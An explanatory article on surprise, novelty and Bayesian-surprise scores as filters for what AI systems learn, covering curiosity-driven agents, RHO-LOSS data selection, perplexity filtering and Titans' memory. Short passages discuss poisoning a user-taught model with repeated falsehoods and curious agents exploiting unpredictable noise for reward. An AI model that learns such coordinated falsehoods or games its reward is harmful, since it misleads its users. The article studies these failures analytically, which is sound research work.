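# Novelty and surprise scores as filters for what an AI system learns

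## What surprise and novelty scores measure

A surprise score measures how poorly a piece of data fits what a model predicted. A novelty score measures how different the data is from anything the system has already seen or stored. Both ideas have a long history in information theory, statistics and psychology, and engineers now use them to choose what an AI system should learn from. A learning filter is a rule that determines whether, or how strongly, incoming data may change the system's long-term memory or its weights (the numbers, adjusted during training, that control how a neural network responds).

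Filters matter most in continual learning, where training goes on as new data arrives and ideally leaves earlier knowledge intact. A system that learns while in use receives a large amount of data that no one has selected. The code editor company Cursor reports that its Tab model, which predicts a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day. Most of those requests would presumably teach the model very little.

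Learning from everything would also do damage. A neural network spreads its knowledge across one shared set of weights, so an update that adds a new fact can overwrite old ones. Researchers first saw this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in toy networks more than 35 years ago, and it persists in large language models, according to Transformer's early 2026 explainer *Teaching AI to learn*. And some of the incoming data is wrong. Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026) point out in *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* that anyone who can talk to a model that learns from its users can try to teach it falsehoods; in 2016, users corrupted one such chatbot within a day.

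### How deployed assistants learn now

Today's assistants mostly do not change their weights in response to a conversation. Transformer notes that telling a model mid-chat that it did a good job has no effect on its weights. The assistant can still appear to learn, because software stores facts about the user in a separate database and adds them to the model's input as text when they seem relevant.

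OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 post about ChatGPT's memory, describes how this storage developed. In April 2024, ChatGPT began saving notes during conversations, mostly when given a strong cue such as an explicit request to remember something. These notes went out of date, such as when a trip they mentioned had ended. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that uses past chats to write memories without being asked. The 2026 version also revises these memories as time passes. All of these versions change the text the model reads without changing the model itself.

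A model's weights change when a company trains a new version, and user data can come in at that point. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page, states that the company may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models when a particular setting is on. By default, it does not train on content from business accounts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the retraining. The company trains a candidate model further, tests it, tries it on a small number of users and then releases it. GPT-4o went through five major updates in roughly its first year. In the April 2025 update, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to raise.

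Cursor updates its coding model much faster, as often as every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or fragments of words) from users' interactions with the current version, turns the users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, and runs a suite of tests before releasing the new version. Cursor calls such frequent updating unusual, since most other providers release a new model only every few months. The filters in these accounts are relevance, explicit requests, user reactions and test results, not surprise scores.

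### Surprise and prediction error

Surprise in the technical sense, also called surprisal, is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to what it then observed:

s(x) = −log p(x)

Surprise is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. An outcome scores 0 nats if the model gave it probability 1, 0.69 nats if it gave it probability 0.5, and 4.6 nats if it gave it probability 0.01. Each halving of the probability adds another 0.69 nats. The score uses a logarithm because the probabilities of successive events multiply, so their logarithms add, and the surprise of a long sequence is the sum of the surprises of its events.

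A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which makes the score cheap to compute for text. Metales and Grabenheinrich take the average over the tokens of an answer y, given a prompt x:

s(y | x) = −(1/n) · Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

If an answer has two tokens, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.01, the score is (0.69 + 4.61) / 2, or 2.65 nats per token. Averaging stops long texts from scoring high just because they are long, but it can also hide a high score on the one token that matters. If 19 tokens in a 20-token sentence have probability 0.9 and one, such as a changed date, has probability 0.01, the sentence averages 0.33 nats per token, less than a fair coin toss. Metales and Grabenheinrich mostly avoid this by scoring only the answer, such as a birthplace, and not the sentence around it.

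The score depends on both the model and the piece of data. The same sentence can score 5 nats under one model and close to zero under another that has already learned it.

Engineers often use prediction error instead of surprisal, especially for images or measurements. The model produces a single estimate ŷ, and the score is the distance between that estimate and the observation y, such as the squared error (y − ŷ)². Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022), in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, collected 18 mathematical definitions of surprise from the literature. They group prediction error separately from surprisal because it uses only the estimate and ignores the rest of the predicted distribution, including how confident the model was. Suppose two weather models both forecast 20 degrees and the temperature reaches 25. Both have an error of 5 degrees. But if the first model's forecast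 is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 degree and the second's has a standard deviation of 10, the surprisal is about 13.4 nats for the first and 3.3 for the second. (These are computed from densities, so the values depend on the unit of temperature, but the gap between them does not.) If the forecasts are always bell curves with the same standard deviation, surprisal is the squared error rescaled and shifted by a constant, so the two scores rank all observations in the same order. This is why much of the literature switches between them without comment.

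Interest in such scores comes partly from psychology, where the idea is that people and animals remember what violates an expectation and forget what is routine. Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, trace this idea to conditioning experiments. An animal that has learned that a tone precedes a puff of air to the eye will learn little about a light that later accompanies the tone. The psychologist Leon Kamin suggested that this was because the puff no longer surprised the animal. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned his suggestion into a formula in which the change in an expectation V is proportional to λ − V, where λ is the level of expectation that the actual outcome supports. Learning stops once V reaches λ. Modirshanechi and colleagues cite studies of human memory that predict a more vivid memory of a stranger's face if the stranger walked past at a moment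 of surprise. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans + MIRAS*, appeal to this research when they introduce Titans, a Google design with a memory that changes most when the input is unexpected. *A Cognitive Lens on Selective Memory in Neural Sequence Models* finds the same pattern in several recent designs, but adds that they copy only the first step of human memory, the writing, and leave out the later replay and consolidation. The analogy is also limited because a surprising sentence in a chat, unlike the surprising event in a conditioning experiment, may describe something that never happened.

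### Novelty

Novelty needs no prediction. To find out whether something is novel, a system compares it with a record of what came before. In one simple version the system stores past examples m₁, m₂ and so on, and the novelty of an input is its distance to the nearest of them:

novelty(x) = minᵢ d(x, mᵢ)

Other versions measure the distance to the centres of clusters of past examples. Others count how many times the system has encountered a situation, N, and lower the score as N rises, for instance as 1/√N.

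Barto and colleagues stress that something can be unexpected without being new. A coworker seen every day is familiar, but still surprising on a beach abroad. New things can also be unsurprising. Twenty tosses of a fair coin produce one of about a million possible sequences, almost certainly one the observer has never seen, but an irregular mix of heads and tails is what anyone would expect.

Novelty and surprise are nevertheless hard to keep apart in practice, because researchers often use one to estimate the other. In a common statistical approach, an input counts as novel if its estimated probability is low, which is the same as having high surprisal. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) train a network on the situations that a game-playing agent has visited and use the network's prediction error as a novelty score, on the grounds that networks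 err less on inputs that resemble their training data. That is reasonable, but the error can also be large for other reasons.

### Bayesian surprise and the coin

Surprisal depends on how improbable an observation was. Bayesian surprise depends on what the observation did to the observer's beliefs. Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, start from an observer who spreads belief over a set of hypotheses M, with probabilities P(M). Data D arrive, and Bayes' theorem turns these into new probabilities P(M | D). Bayesian surprise is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, of the new beliefs from the old:

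S(D) = Σ P(M | D) · log ( P(M | D) / P(M) )

If the beliefs stay as they were, every ratio is 1, every logarithm is 0, and so is the score.

Bayesian surprise can be zero even when surprisal is not. Suppose an observer knows that a coin is fair. Each result has probability 0.5 and a surprisal of 0.69 nats, no matter how many times the coin has been tossed. The Bayesian surprise is always zero, because no result can change what the observer believes about the coin.

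Now suppose the coin may be fair or two-headed, and the observer gives each possibility probability 0.5. Heads then has probability 0.75. Seeing heads raises the observer's belief that the coin is two-headed from one half to two thirds, and seeing tails lowers it to zero.

| Observation | Surprise (nats) | Bayesian surprise (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Coin known to be fair, either side | 0.69 | 0 |
| Fair or two-headed coin, heads | 0.29 | 0.06 |
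| Fair or two-headed coin, tails | 1.39 | 0.69 |

The first two rows rank in opposite orders on the two scores. Heads from the doubtful coin is the less surprising event, but it is the only one of the two that the observer learns from. A single tails removes the doubt, so every later toss belongs in the first row.

Itti and Baldi make a similar argument against treating outliers as informative. An observation with a probability of one in a thousand under each of two rival hypotheses has a surprisal of 6.9 nats but doesn't help decide between them. In their video measurements, a stream of randomly coloured pixels kept activating simple feature detectors, but its Bayesian surprise soon fell.

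Bayesian surprise is therefore probably the better basis for a learning filter in principle, but it has three practical drawbacks. First, computing it requires a full distribution of belief over hypotheses. An ordinary neural network has only one fixed value for each weight, so engineers must approximate the distribution. Second, Barto and colleagues observe that Bayesian surprise is a result of learning, not its cause, so a filter would have to carry out or simulate an update to find out whether it was worth making. Third, *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) warns that as data accumulate, each new observation changes beliefs less, until even a rare but important anomaly barely raises the score. For example, one more toss can shift a running average of 10 tosses by at most 1/11, but a running average of 10,000 tosses by at most about 1/10,000.

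### Uncertainty that data can remove

The observer has two kinds of uncertainty about the doubtful coin. The first is about which coin it is, and it is reducible (epistemic) because more tosses would settle it. The second arises if the coin is fair. The observer then cannot know which side will land up next, and this uncertainty is irreducible (aleatoric) because no number of tosses would remove it. For the first toss, the average surprise is 0.56 nats. Of this, 0.35 nats is irreducible and would remain even if the observer knew which coin it was. The other 0.22 nats, allowing for rounding, is reducible and equals the average Bayesian surprise. A surprisal score is a single number for each toss and does not show how much of the surprise more data could remove.

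Burda and colleagues list four sources of prediction error: too few similar examples in training, randomness in the thing being predicted, a model that lacks necessary information or is too limited to fit the problem, and a training process that fails to find the best available solution. Only the lack of similar examples makes prediction error useful as a sign of novelty. Error from missing information or a limited model doesn't fit neatly into either reducible or irreducible uncertainty, because more data of the same sort won't remove it, but a better sensor or a larger model might.

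### Three questions for a filter

A filter may have to assess up to three things about a piece of data: whether it is new to the system, whether the system can learn it (meaning that training on it would improve later predictions), and whether it is true. Metales and Grabenheinrich use a similar division in their test, which checks separately whether a claim is new, whether it contradicts what the model already holds, and whether the evidence supports it.

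Whether data are new to a model, whether they are true, and whether the model can learn something useful from them are separate questions. Last week's lottery numbers are new and true but don't help predict next week's. A rule the model has already learned is true but adds nothing. A harder case is a university assistant that has to keep up with changing regulations, one of the uses Metales and Grabenheinrich have in mind. A student tells it that the deadline for registering a thesis has moved from 1 March to 15 March. This is new to a model trained on the old rules, and a single date is easy to learn. Whether it is true depends on what the university decided, and the model would give the new date the same low probability if the student had made it up.

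## Noise that stays surprising in curious agents and mislabelled data

A filter that favours surprising data helps only if the model can learn to predict what it now predicts badly. A model can learn to predict unfamiliar data, but random data stay surprising however long it trains. Researchers ran into this problem with game-playing agents that are rewarded for their own prediction errors, and with image classifiers that train mostly on the examples they get most wrong.

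### The noisy television

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions and learns to repeat those that bring a reward. In some games the rewards are so rare that an agent moving at random hardly ever finds one, so engineers add a second reward for curiosity. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, trace the idea to two papers that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1991. The agent trains a world model, a network that predicts the next observation from the current one and the chosen action. The curiosity reward is the distance between the prediction ô and the observation o that actually follows:

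curiosity reward = ‖o − ô‖

As the agent explores a place, the world model improves, the reward there shrinks, and the agent moves on to somewhere less familiar.

An agent rewarded for its prediction errors collects the most reward by staying in front of a television showing static, because no frame helps to predict the next and the error never falls. Burda and colleagues present this as a thought experiment, but they also found a real case in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game set in a maze of rooms. They ran the game with a common setting that sometimes repeats the player's last action at random. An agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next observation moved back and forth between two rooms, because near the boundary it could not know whether one more step would take it across. It averaged 400 points, while an agent with no curiosity reward averaged 2,497.

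An agent's score can rise even while it is caught in this trap. In Bank Heist, another Atari game, the banks reappear in random places each time the player's car leaves the maze and comes back. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) describes a curious agent that kept driving in and out of the maze while dropping dynamite, whose explosions it also could not predict. Its score went up because a bank sometimes reappeared on top of the car, but it covered less and less of the maze.

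### Predicting a fixed random network

Of the four sources of prediction error described earlier, only a lack of similar examples is a reason to explore. Random Network Distillation, the repair that Burda and colleagues propose, changes what the agent has to predict. It uses two networks. The first, f, has random weights that never change. The second, f̂, trains on the observations the agent has collected and tries to reproduce the first network's output:

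curiosity reward = ‖f̂(o) − f(o)‖²

The output f(o) is meaningless, but it is always the same for a given observation, so the prediction target has no randomness. The designers can also choose an f that f̂ is able to match, which rules out errors from a model that is too limited. The remaining error comes mostly from a lack of similar training examples. In a small test with images of handwritten digits, Burda and colleagues trained f̂ on many zeros and a varying number of examples of a second digit. The error on new images of the second digit fell as its share of the training data grew.

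In Montezuma's Revenge this agent averaged 8,152 points, well above the human average of 4,753. Once it had collected the points it could reliably get, though, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that such dangerous moments are hard to reach and so stay rare in the agent's experience. That rarity keeps them novel even though they aren't much use.

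The method also has a television problem. The random network gives a fixed answer for each image, but if the screen keeps showing new images, f̂ has been trained on few like them. Mavor-Parker and colleagues gave agents in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders an extra action that replaced the next game frame with a picture from a large collection of photographs. Agents using Random Network Distillation were drawn to the pictures, probably because the supply of unseen ones was so large.

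### Subtracting the expected noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues kept the prediction of the next observation and added an estimate of how noisy it would be. Their network has two outputs, the prediction ô and a variance σ̂², and the agent's reward is

curiosity reward = (o − ô)² − η · σ̂²

averaged over the parts of the observation, where η sets how much of the estimated noise to subtract. The network learns the variance without anyone labelling which events are random. It trains to minimise

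loss = (o − ô)² / (2σ̂²) + (λ/2) · log σ̂²

A higher predicted variance reduces the penalty for a bad prediction in the first term but increases the second term. If the average squared error on some kind of event is E, the loss is lowest when σ̂² = E/λ. With λ = 1 and η = 1, the predicted variance settles at the average squared error, so once the network has learned how noisy the television's static is, the agent gets zero reward on average for watching it.

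In a test with pairs of digit images, a 0 was always followed by the same 0, and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. When the reward was plain prediction error, it stayed higher for the random pairs. When the variance was subtracted, the rewards for the two kinds of pair became equal. In a small grid world with several rooms, one action filled about half of the agent's view with random values. An agent driven by plain curiosity then visited far fewer places, while the new agent was almost unaffected. The new agent also did best in Mario and Space Invaders when the photograph button was available. Without the button, Random Network Distillation and a second established method did better, so the gain seems to be specific to noise.

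Mavor-Parker and colleagues concede that the variance may include more than noise. The second output learns from the first one's errors, so a pattern that is hard but learnable can look like noise until the network learns it. The variance estimates are also least reliable on unfamiliar observations, which are the ones an exploring agent seeks.

### Rewarding learning progress

Another fix is to reward the agent for reducing its prediction error, however large that error is. Static earns no reward because its error stays large. Schmidhuber suggested this too in 1991, but Burda and colleagues thought such methods required too much computation to scale up.

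Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, propose a cheaper version called Learning Progress Monitoring. The agent updates its world model at regular intervals and keeps a record of recent errors. From this record it trains a second network, the error model g, to predict how large an error the previous version of the world model would have made after a given observation and action. The reward compares this with the current error:

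curiosity reward = g(o, a) − log(current mean squared error)

The error model also works in logarithms. If the previous version would have had an error of 0.20 and the current one has 0.10, the reward is log 2, or 0.69. If both have an error of 0.25, as they would on static, the reward is zero.

Keeping the old world model and comparing it with the new one on the same observation would be simpler, but Hou and colleagues prove that the result can be negative even when the model has learned something, because one observation is a noisy sample. Averaging through the error model avoids this. Under simplifying assumptions, including noise that follows a bell curve, they also prove that the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain, which is the Bayesian surprise defined earlier. A large change in the model's beliefs therefore guarantees a large reward, but not the reverse.

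On the digit pairs, Hou and colleagues' method stopped rewarding both kinds of pair after about 150 training steps. The variance method took about 400 steps and rewarded the two kinds unequally in the meantime. Hou and colleagues then tested a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit, in one version without noise and two with it. Their agent visited 1,348 places on average, 7.6% more than the next best method, but a novelty score did best in the noise-free maze.

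The trade-off is clearer in MountainCar, a task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. Hou and colleagues measured the share of possible states each agent visited, with and without an action that produced random observations.

| Curiosity reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several world models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
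| Random Network Distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Error minus predicted variance | 33.0% | 13.2% |

Learning progress lost the least performance when noise was added, but four of the six rival methods explored more without noise. Its six-point lead under noise is uncertain, since there were only five runs and its results varied by about 15 points between them. There is better evidence that its performance dropped much less than the others' did.

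Bhaskara and Wang compared several of these ideas in a minimal setting, a grid of 900 cells. In one half, each cell always shows its own fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels. In the other half, cells show a new random pattern on every visit. After 35,000 steps, they measured how well the agent's world model predicted the learnable half.

| Curiosity reward | Final error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
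| Plain prediction error | 7.11 |
| Random Network Distillation on the patterns | 6.84 |
| Number of earlier visits to the cell | 5.59 |
| Fall in error after one update | 2.94 |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Random Network Distillation on the cell's position | 2.22 |
| Error minus a learned noise floor | 1.86 |

A model that predicts a value midway between black and white for every pixel has an error of 7.07 on any pattern. With plain curiosity, the agent therefore learned nothing useful about the learnable half of the world.

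Bhaskara and Wang's own method did best. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the error that will remain at each cell once the world model has finished learning, and the agent is rewarded only for error above this floor. Learning how hard a cell is to predict is easier than learning what it will show, and the critic's estimate for the random cells was within 5% of the true floor by step 400. Rewarding the fall in error after a single update did worse than moving at random, which fits Hou and colleagues' warning about single observations, although the comparison did not include their averaged version. Random movement was a strong baseline here because the grid has no obstacles. Bhaskara and Wang have not yet tested their method in a larger environment.

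### High loss and wrong labels

A curious agent chooses where to go, whereas engineers can choose which images a classifier trains on, and many have used a surprise score to do so. A classifier gives a probability to each possible label, and its loss on an example measures how surprising the data set's label is under those probabilities. Training on high-loss examples is therefore a form of surprise-based filtering.

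A model learns little from examples it already classifies confidently, so some methods save computation by concentrating training on examples with high loss. *Accelerating Deep Learning by Focusing on the Biggest Losers* (2019) describes Selective-Backprop, which ranks each example's loss among recent losses and uses higher-ranked examples more often. Other methods select the examples with the highest loss from each batch.

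In *Prioritized training on points that are learnable*, Mindermann, Razzak and colleagues (2021) gave random labels to 10% of the training images in three data sets, then trained on the images with the highest loss. The chosen images were overwhelmingly the mislabelled ones, and accuracy was far lower than when training on a random selection.

Mislabelled examples get high surprise scores because surprise rises as the probability the model gives the label falls. A classifier that has learned what a cat looks like gives "truck" a tiny probability for a picture of a cat, so if the picture is labelled "truck", the loss is very large. As the model improves, wrong labels stand out more. If a tenth of the labels are wrong and the filter keeps only the highest-scoring tenth of each batch, every example it keeps may be mislabelled.

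A year later, Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues published a longer study with more data sets, *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable* (2022). The table gives the final accuracy of classifiers trained on the highest-loss images, on randomly selected images, and with the repair described below. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes, and Clothing-1M contains over a million images from the web, many of them mislabelled.

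| Data set | Highest loss | Random | Reducible holdout loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 87% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10, 10% random labels | 28% | 85% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42% | 54% | 61% |
| CIFAR-100, 10% random labels | 4% | 50% | 60% |
| Clothing-1M | 65% | 70% | 72% |

On clean CIFAR-10, choosing by loss beat random selection. Ten per cent of wrong labels was enough to ruin it.

Avoiding noisy examples isn't enough. In the 2021 experiments, choosing the images that a separately trained model found easiest did no better than random selection, because the main model had already learned many of them. Bayesian surprise doesn't completely solve the problem either. Mindermann and colleagues tested a method that picks the examples whose labels are expected to change the model's beliefs most. When they mixed in 20% images of pure static, about 20% of the images it picked were static, the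 same share as random selection would give. Static is unfamiliar, so its label gives some information about the model's weights, but that information doesn't help with real photographs.

### Reducible holdout loss

Mindermann and colleagues' fix, RHO-LOSS, is based on the goal of training, which is to predict new data well. The best example to train on is therefore the one that would most improve predictions on a holdout set, a sample of data kept out of training. Finding it by training on every candidate would take far too much computation, so RHO-LOSS uses Bayes' theorem to avoid doing that.

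Let D be the data the model has trained on so far, H the holdout set with inputs x_H and labels y_H, and (x, y) a candidate example with its label. The goal is to choose the candidate that makes the holdout labels most probable. By Bayes' theorem,

p(y_H | x_H, D, x, y) = p(y | x, D, H) · p(y_H | x_H, D) / p(y | x, D)

This assumes that an input without its label carries no information about the other labels. The factor p(y_H | x_H, D) doesn't depend on the candidate, so it cannot affect the ranking. Taking logarithms and dropping it leaves

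score(x, y) = log p(y | x, D, H) − log p(y | x, D)

Since the loss L is the negative logarithm of the probability, this is the same as

score(x, y) = L(y | x, D) − L(y | x, D, H)

An example's value is its surprise to the current model minus its surprise to a model also trained on the holdout set. Computing this value does not require training on the example.

The second model would still need constant retraining, so Mindermann and colleagues train it once, on the holdout set alone:

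RHO-LOSS(x, y) = L(y | x, D) − L(y | x, H)

They call the second term the irreducible holdout loss. A model trained on similar data, but not on the example itself, can predict a correct label fairly well but cannot predict a random mistake. Three made-up examples show how the subtraction works.

| Example | Loss of current model | Loss of holdout model | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already learned | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
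| Mislabelled | 4.0 | 3.9 | 0.1 |
| Useful | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 |

A filter that selects for high loss in the current model picks the mislabelled example, while one that selects for low loss in the holdout model picks the example the current model has already learned. Subtracting the holdout loss from the current loss and selecting for the largest difference picks the useful example. The current model assigns the useful label a probability of 14% and the holdout model assigns it 82%, so there is a pattern the current model has yet to learn. For the wrong label, the probabilities are 1.8% and 2.0%.

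The approximations are fairly rough. On a simple data set, Mindermann and colleagues compared the practical score with one that took much more computation, since they retrained five networks after every step. The rank correlation (1 would mean identical rankings) was 0.63 with a fixed holdout model and 0.51 when that model was also smaller. The method still worked well. On Clothing-1M it reached 69% accuracy after 2 epochs (an epoch is normally one pass through the data), while random selection needed 30. Averaged over several network designs, it took 18 times fewer steps. The holdout model had trained on a tenth as much data and was only 62% accurate, worse than the models it helped to train.

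The method reduces computation by less than it reduces training steps. It scores ten candidates for each one it keeps, and scoring a candidate takes up to a third as much computation as training on it, so scoring adds up to 3.3 steps' worth of computation to each training step. Mindermann and colleagues put the total reduction in computation on Clothing-1M at a factor of 2.7, which is still large but much less than the factor of 18 for steps. They count steps because scoring is easy to spread over extra machines.

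*No Train No Gain* (2023) tested RHO-LOSS and Selective-Backprop on language models with a fixed time budget. After 24 hours, ordinary training had a validation loss of 2.10 (lower is better), compared with 2.16 for RHO-LOSS and 2.18 for Selective-Backprop. When the time spent on selection was not counted, RHO-LOSS did slightly better than ordinary training, at 2.19 against 2.21. So it seemed to choose somewhat better text, but the gain was too small to make up for the selection time. *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning* (2025) tries to reduce this overhead by using a language model's ability to learn from examples in its input to estimate the holdout loss. This removes the separate holdout model and lets the scores change as training proceeds.

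Researchers have also brought the same subtraction back to reinforcement learning. Many agents store past experiences and train on them again, and a popular method picks those with the largest error. Sujit, Nath and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss*, point out that an experience with a random outcome then keeps its high priority however often the agent revisits it. An agent has no fixed holdout set, so they use an older copy of its network, which many such agents already keep to stabilise training. An experience gets a high priority only if its error is larger under the current network than under the older copy. If both errors are large, the experience is probably noise. Across four groups of benchmark tasks, this method did better than choosing by error alone.

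### Choosing text for language models

Developers of language models usually work with perplexity, the exponential of the average surprise per token. Perplexity ranks texts in the same order as average surprise, so a filter can use either measure to the same effect.

Developers often discard text with high perplexity. *LegalOne* (2026), which describes a family of models for Chinese law, discards every document with a perplexity above 30, or about 3.4 nats per token, because such documents were often garbled or off topic. *SynthCoder* (2025), which describes a code-completion model, drops the 5% of examples with the lowest perplexity, as already mastered, and the 5% with the highest, as more likely to contain errors. Both rules treat extreme surprise as a sign of noise, whereas a curious agent seeks it out.

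It is doubtful that the more surprising of the remaining examples teach a model more. *Rethinking Data Selection* (Pandia, Misra and Ettinger, 2026) compared five difficulty scores, including perplexity, for choosing examples to fine-tune (further train on a chosen task) two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. On three sets of multiple-choice questions, picking examples at random usually worked as well as picking the hardest ones, and often better.

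Pandia and colleagues attribute this to poor coverage, because difficult examples tend to resemble one another and selecting them leaves out much of the task. They sorted the training data into clusters of similar examples and compared each cluster's share of the selection with its share of the full data. Accuracy was lower the more these shares differed, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. Picking one example from each cluster, regardless of difficulty, matched random selection on the question sets and generally beat it on Tülu 3, a broad mixture of training data.

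In the Tülu 3 results, selecting for surprise appears to do the most harm when the filter is strict. The researchers cut the data to 50,000 examples and trained on a fraction of them. A model trained on the most perplexing 1%, or 500 examples, scored 11.5% on a set of reasoning problems and 6.5% on a programming test, while one trained on a random 500 scored 47.4% and 30.8%. With 10% of the data, choosing by perplexity matched random selection or did slightly better. With 25%, it matched random selection on reasoning but did worse on programming, at 31.4% against 37.5%. Scores on a third test, of general knowledge, hardly changed whatever the method. Taking the most perplexing example from each cluster brought no improvement either, even though coverage was good.

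Other recent work is divided. *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) estimated how much each piece of code in a training set helped with various programming tasks. The relation between this benefit and perplexity changed shape from task to task, and the differences were too small for perplexity to pick out the useful pieces. *PPL-Factory* (2026) adapts a perplexity-based choice to the task and the amount of data allowed, and it beat training on the full data set on reasoning tasks. Perplexity may therefore still be useful as part of a more careful rule, although a fixed preference for the highest scores has done badly.

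Large models may not need much filtering. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that, with enough computation, raw web text gave a lower loss than filtered versions of it. The filters were rules of thumb and quality classifiers, not surprise scores, but the result suggests that a large training run can tolerate a lot of noise. The comparison was based on loss, so it does not show which false statements the models learned.

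Learning progress can also guide the choice of training data. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure of how much structure a model with limited computing power can learn from data, rather than how unpredictable the data are. It cites earlier work that shifted training towards the kinds of text on which the loss was falling fastest. Such text often starts with a high loss because it contains more to learn. A single surprise score can't distinguish a high loss that is falling from one that isn't, so the loss has to be measured repeatedly.

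### Learnable falsehoods and the holdout set

The repairs work because random errors have no pattern. But when many people repeat a falsehood in the same form, it has a pattern that language models can learn, as Metales and Grabenheinrich found.

In the university assistant example, suppose the real thesis deadline is still 1 March, but a group of students keeps telling the assistant it is 15 March. The false date has high surprise under the current model, with a loss of, say, 4.0. RHO-LOSS assumes that the holdout set comes from the same source as the training data, so here it would be another sample of student chats, many with the same false date. A model trained on those chats would have learned the false date and might have a loss of 0.2 on it. The reducible loss is then 3.8, about twice that of the useful example in the table above. A score based on learning progress would also favour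 the false date, because the error on it falls quickly once training starts.

The university could instead build the holdout set from documents it has checked. The holdout model would then assign 15 March about the same surprise as the current model does, and the score would drop to about 0.1 (4.0 − 3.9). But if the university had moved the deadline and the checked documents were a week old, the true date would get the same score and the filter would reject it as noise. With this holdout set, the filter accepts what trusted sources already support, which is of limited help to an assistant that is supposed to pick up changes.

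Mindermann and colleagues hint at this dependence when they suggest that an unbiased holdout set might keep biases in the training data out of the model. The strengths and faults of the holdout set carry over to the selection, and a loss computed with that set can't be used to check whether the set's contents are true. Someone has to verify them by other means and keep the set up to date so that the filter can accept real changes.

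## Titans and memory written in proportion to surprise

RHO-LOSS uses a holdout set to choose examples for a planned training run. Titans has no holdout set and filters text while it is in use. Its memory is a small network whose weights change as the model reads, and more surprising text changes them more. The surprise score determines how strongly each piece of text is written into memory, not whether it is accepted or rejected outright.

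Google researchers designed Titans for long documents. Most language models are transformers, which use attention to compare each token with every earlier token in the input. This gives precise recall, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. Recurrent models compress earlier text into a memory of fixed size, which takes less computation but loses detail. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) combines the two approaches, using attention for a limited stretch of recent text and a memory network for what came before. It also has a set of learned vectors, the same for every input, that hold general knowledge about the task.

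### How the memory learns

The model represents each token as a list of numbers, x. Three learned matrices turn it into a key, a value and a query:

k = x · W_K,  v = x · W_V,  q = x · W_Q

The key works like an address and the value is the content to store there. The memory M is a small network that should return the value when it receives the key, so its loss is the squared distance between what it returns and the value:

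ℓ(M; x) = ‖M(k) − v‖²

To look something up, the model feeds the query q into M and leaves M's weights alone. To store something, it takes a training step. The gradient ∇ℓ gives the direction in which M's weights would have to move to raise the loss fastest, and how steeply the loss would rise. The simplest update moves them the opposite way, with a step size θ:

Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ − θₜ · ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; xₜ)

Behrouz and colleagues call this gradient the surprise. It is a form of prediction error, and it differs from surprisal because the formula contains no probability. The memory predicts the stored value, not the next word, so a rare word can leave the memory almost unchanged if M already returns roughly the right value for its key. Titans scales every key to length 1, so in a single-layer memory the gradient's size is exactly twice the error. In a deeper memory, the gradient's size also depends on the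 current weights, so it tracks the error less closely.

Large surprises fade quickly under this rule. After a few big steps the gradient can become very small, and the model may then store little of what follows, even if it belongs to the same event. Titans therefore keeps a running total S, which adds past surprise to the surprise of the current token:

Sₜ = ηₜ · Sₜ₋₁ − θₜ · ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; xₜ)

Engineers know this technique as momentum. If η is close to 1, the memory keeps moving in the direction of the earlier surprise. If η is close to 0, for instance because the topic has changed, the earlier surprise drops out. The last addition is a forgetting gate α, between 0 and 1, which shrinks the old memory before the new content goes in:

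Mₜ = (1 − αₜ) · Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

Learning happens in two loops. In the outer loop, which is ordinary training, the model learns the three matrices, the attention weights, the fixed task vectors and the functions that compute θ, η and α from the current token. These then stay the same. In the inner loop, while the model reads, only M and the running total S change. The outer loop can teach the model to take small steps on some kinds of token, which gives it some control over how much surprise changes M. But the model learns this control by predicting text, so it will learn whatever improves prediction, whether or not the text is true.

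### A memory that holds one number

Suppose the memory is a single number M, currently 2, updated with a step size of 0.05 and no momentum or forgetting. For an incoming value v, the loss is (M − v)² and its gradient with respect to M is 2(M − v).

If the value 2.1 arrives, the gradient is −0.2 and the memory rises by 0.01, from 2.0 to 2.01. If the value 12 arrives, the gradient is −20 and the memory rises by 1.0, to 3.0. The second value has a hundred times the effect of the first. The calculation doesn't depend on whether 12 is correct, so the memory would rise by 1.0 whether the quantity had really changed or someone had misplaced the decimal point in 1.2.

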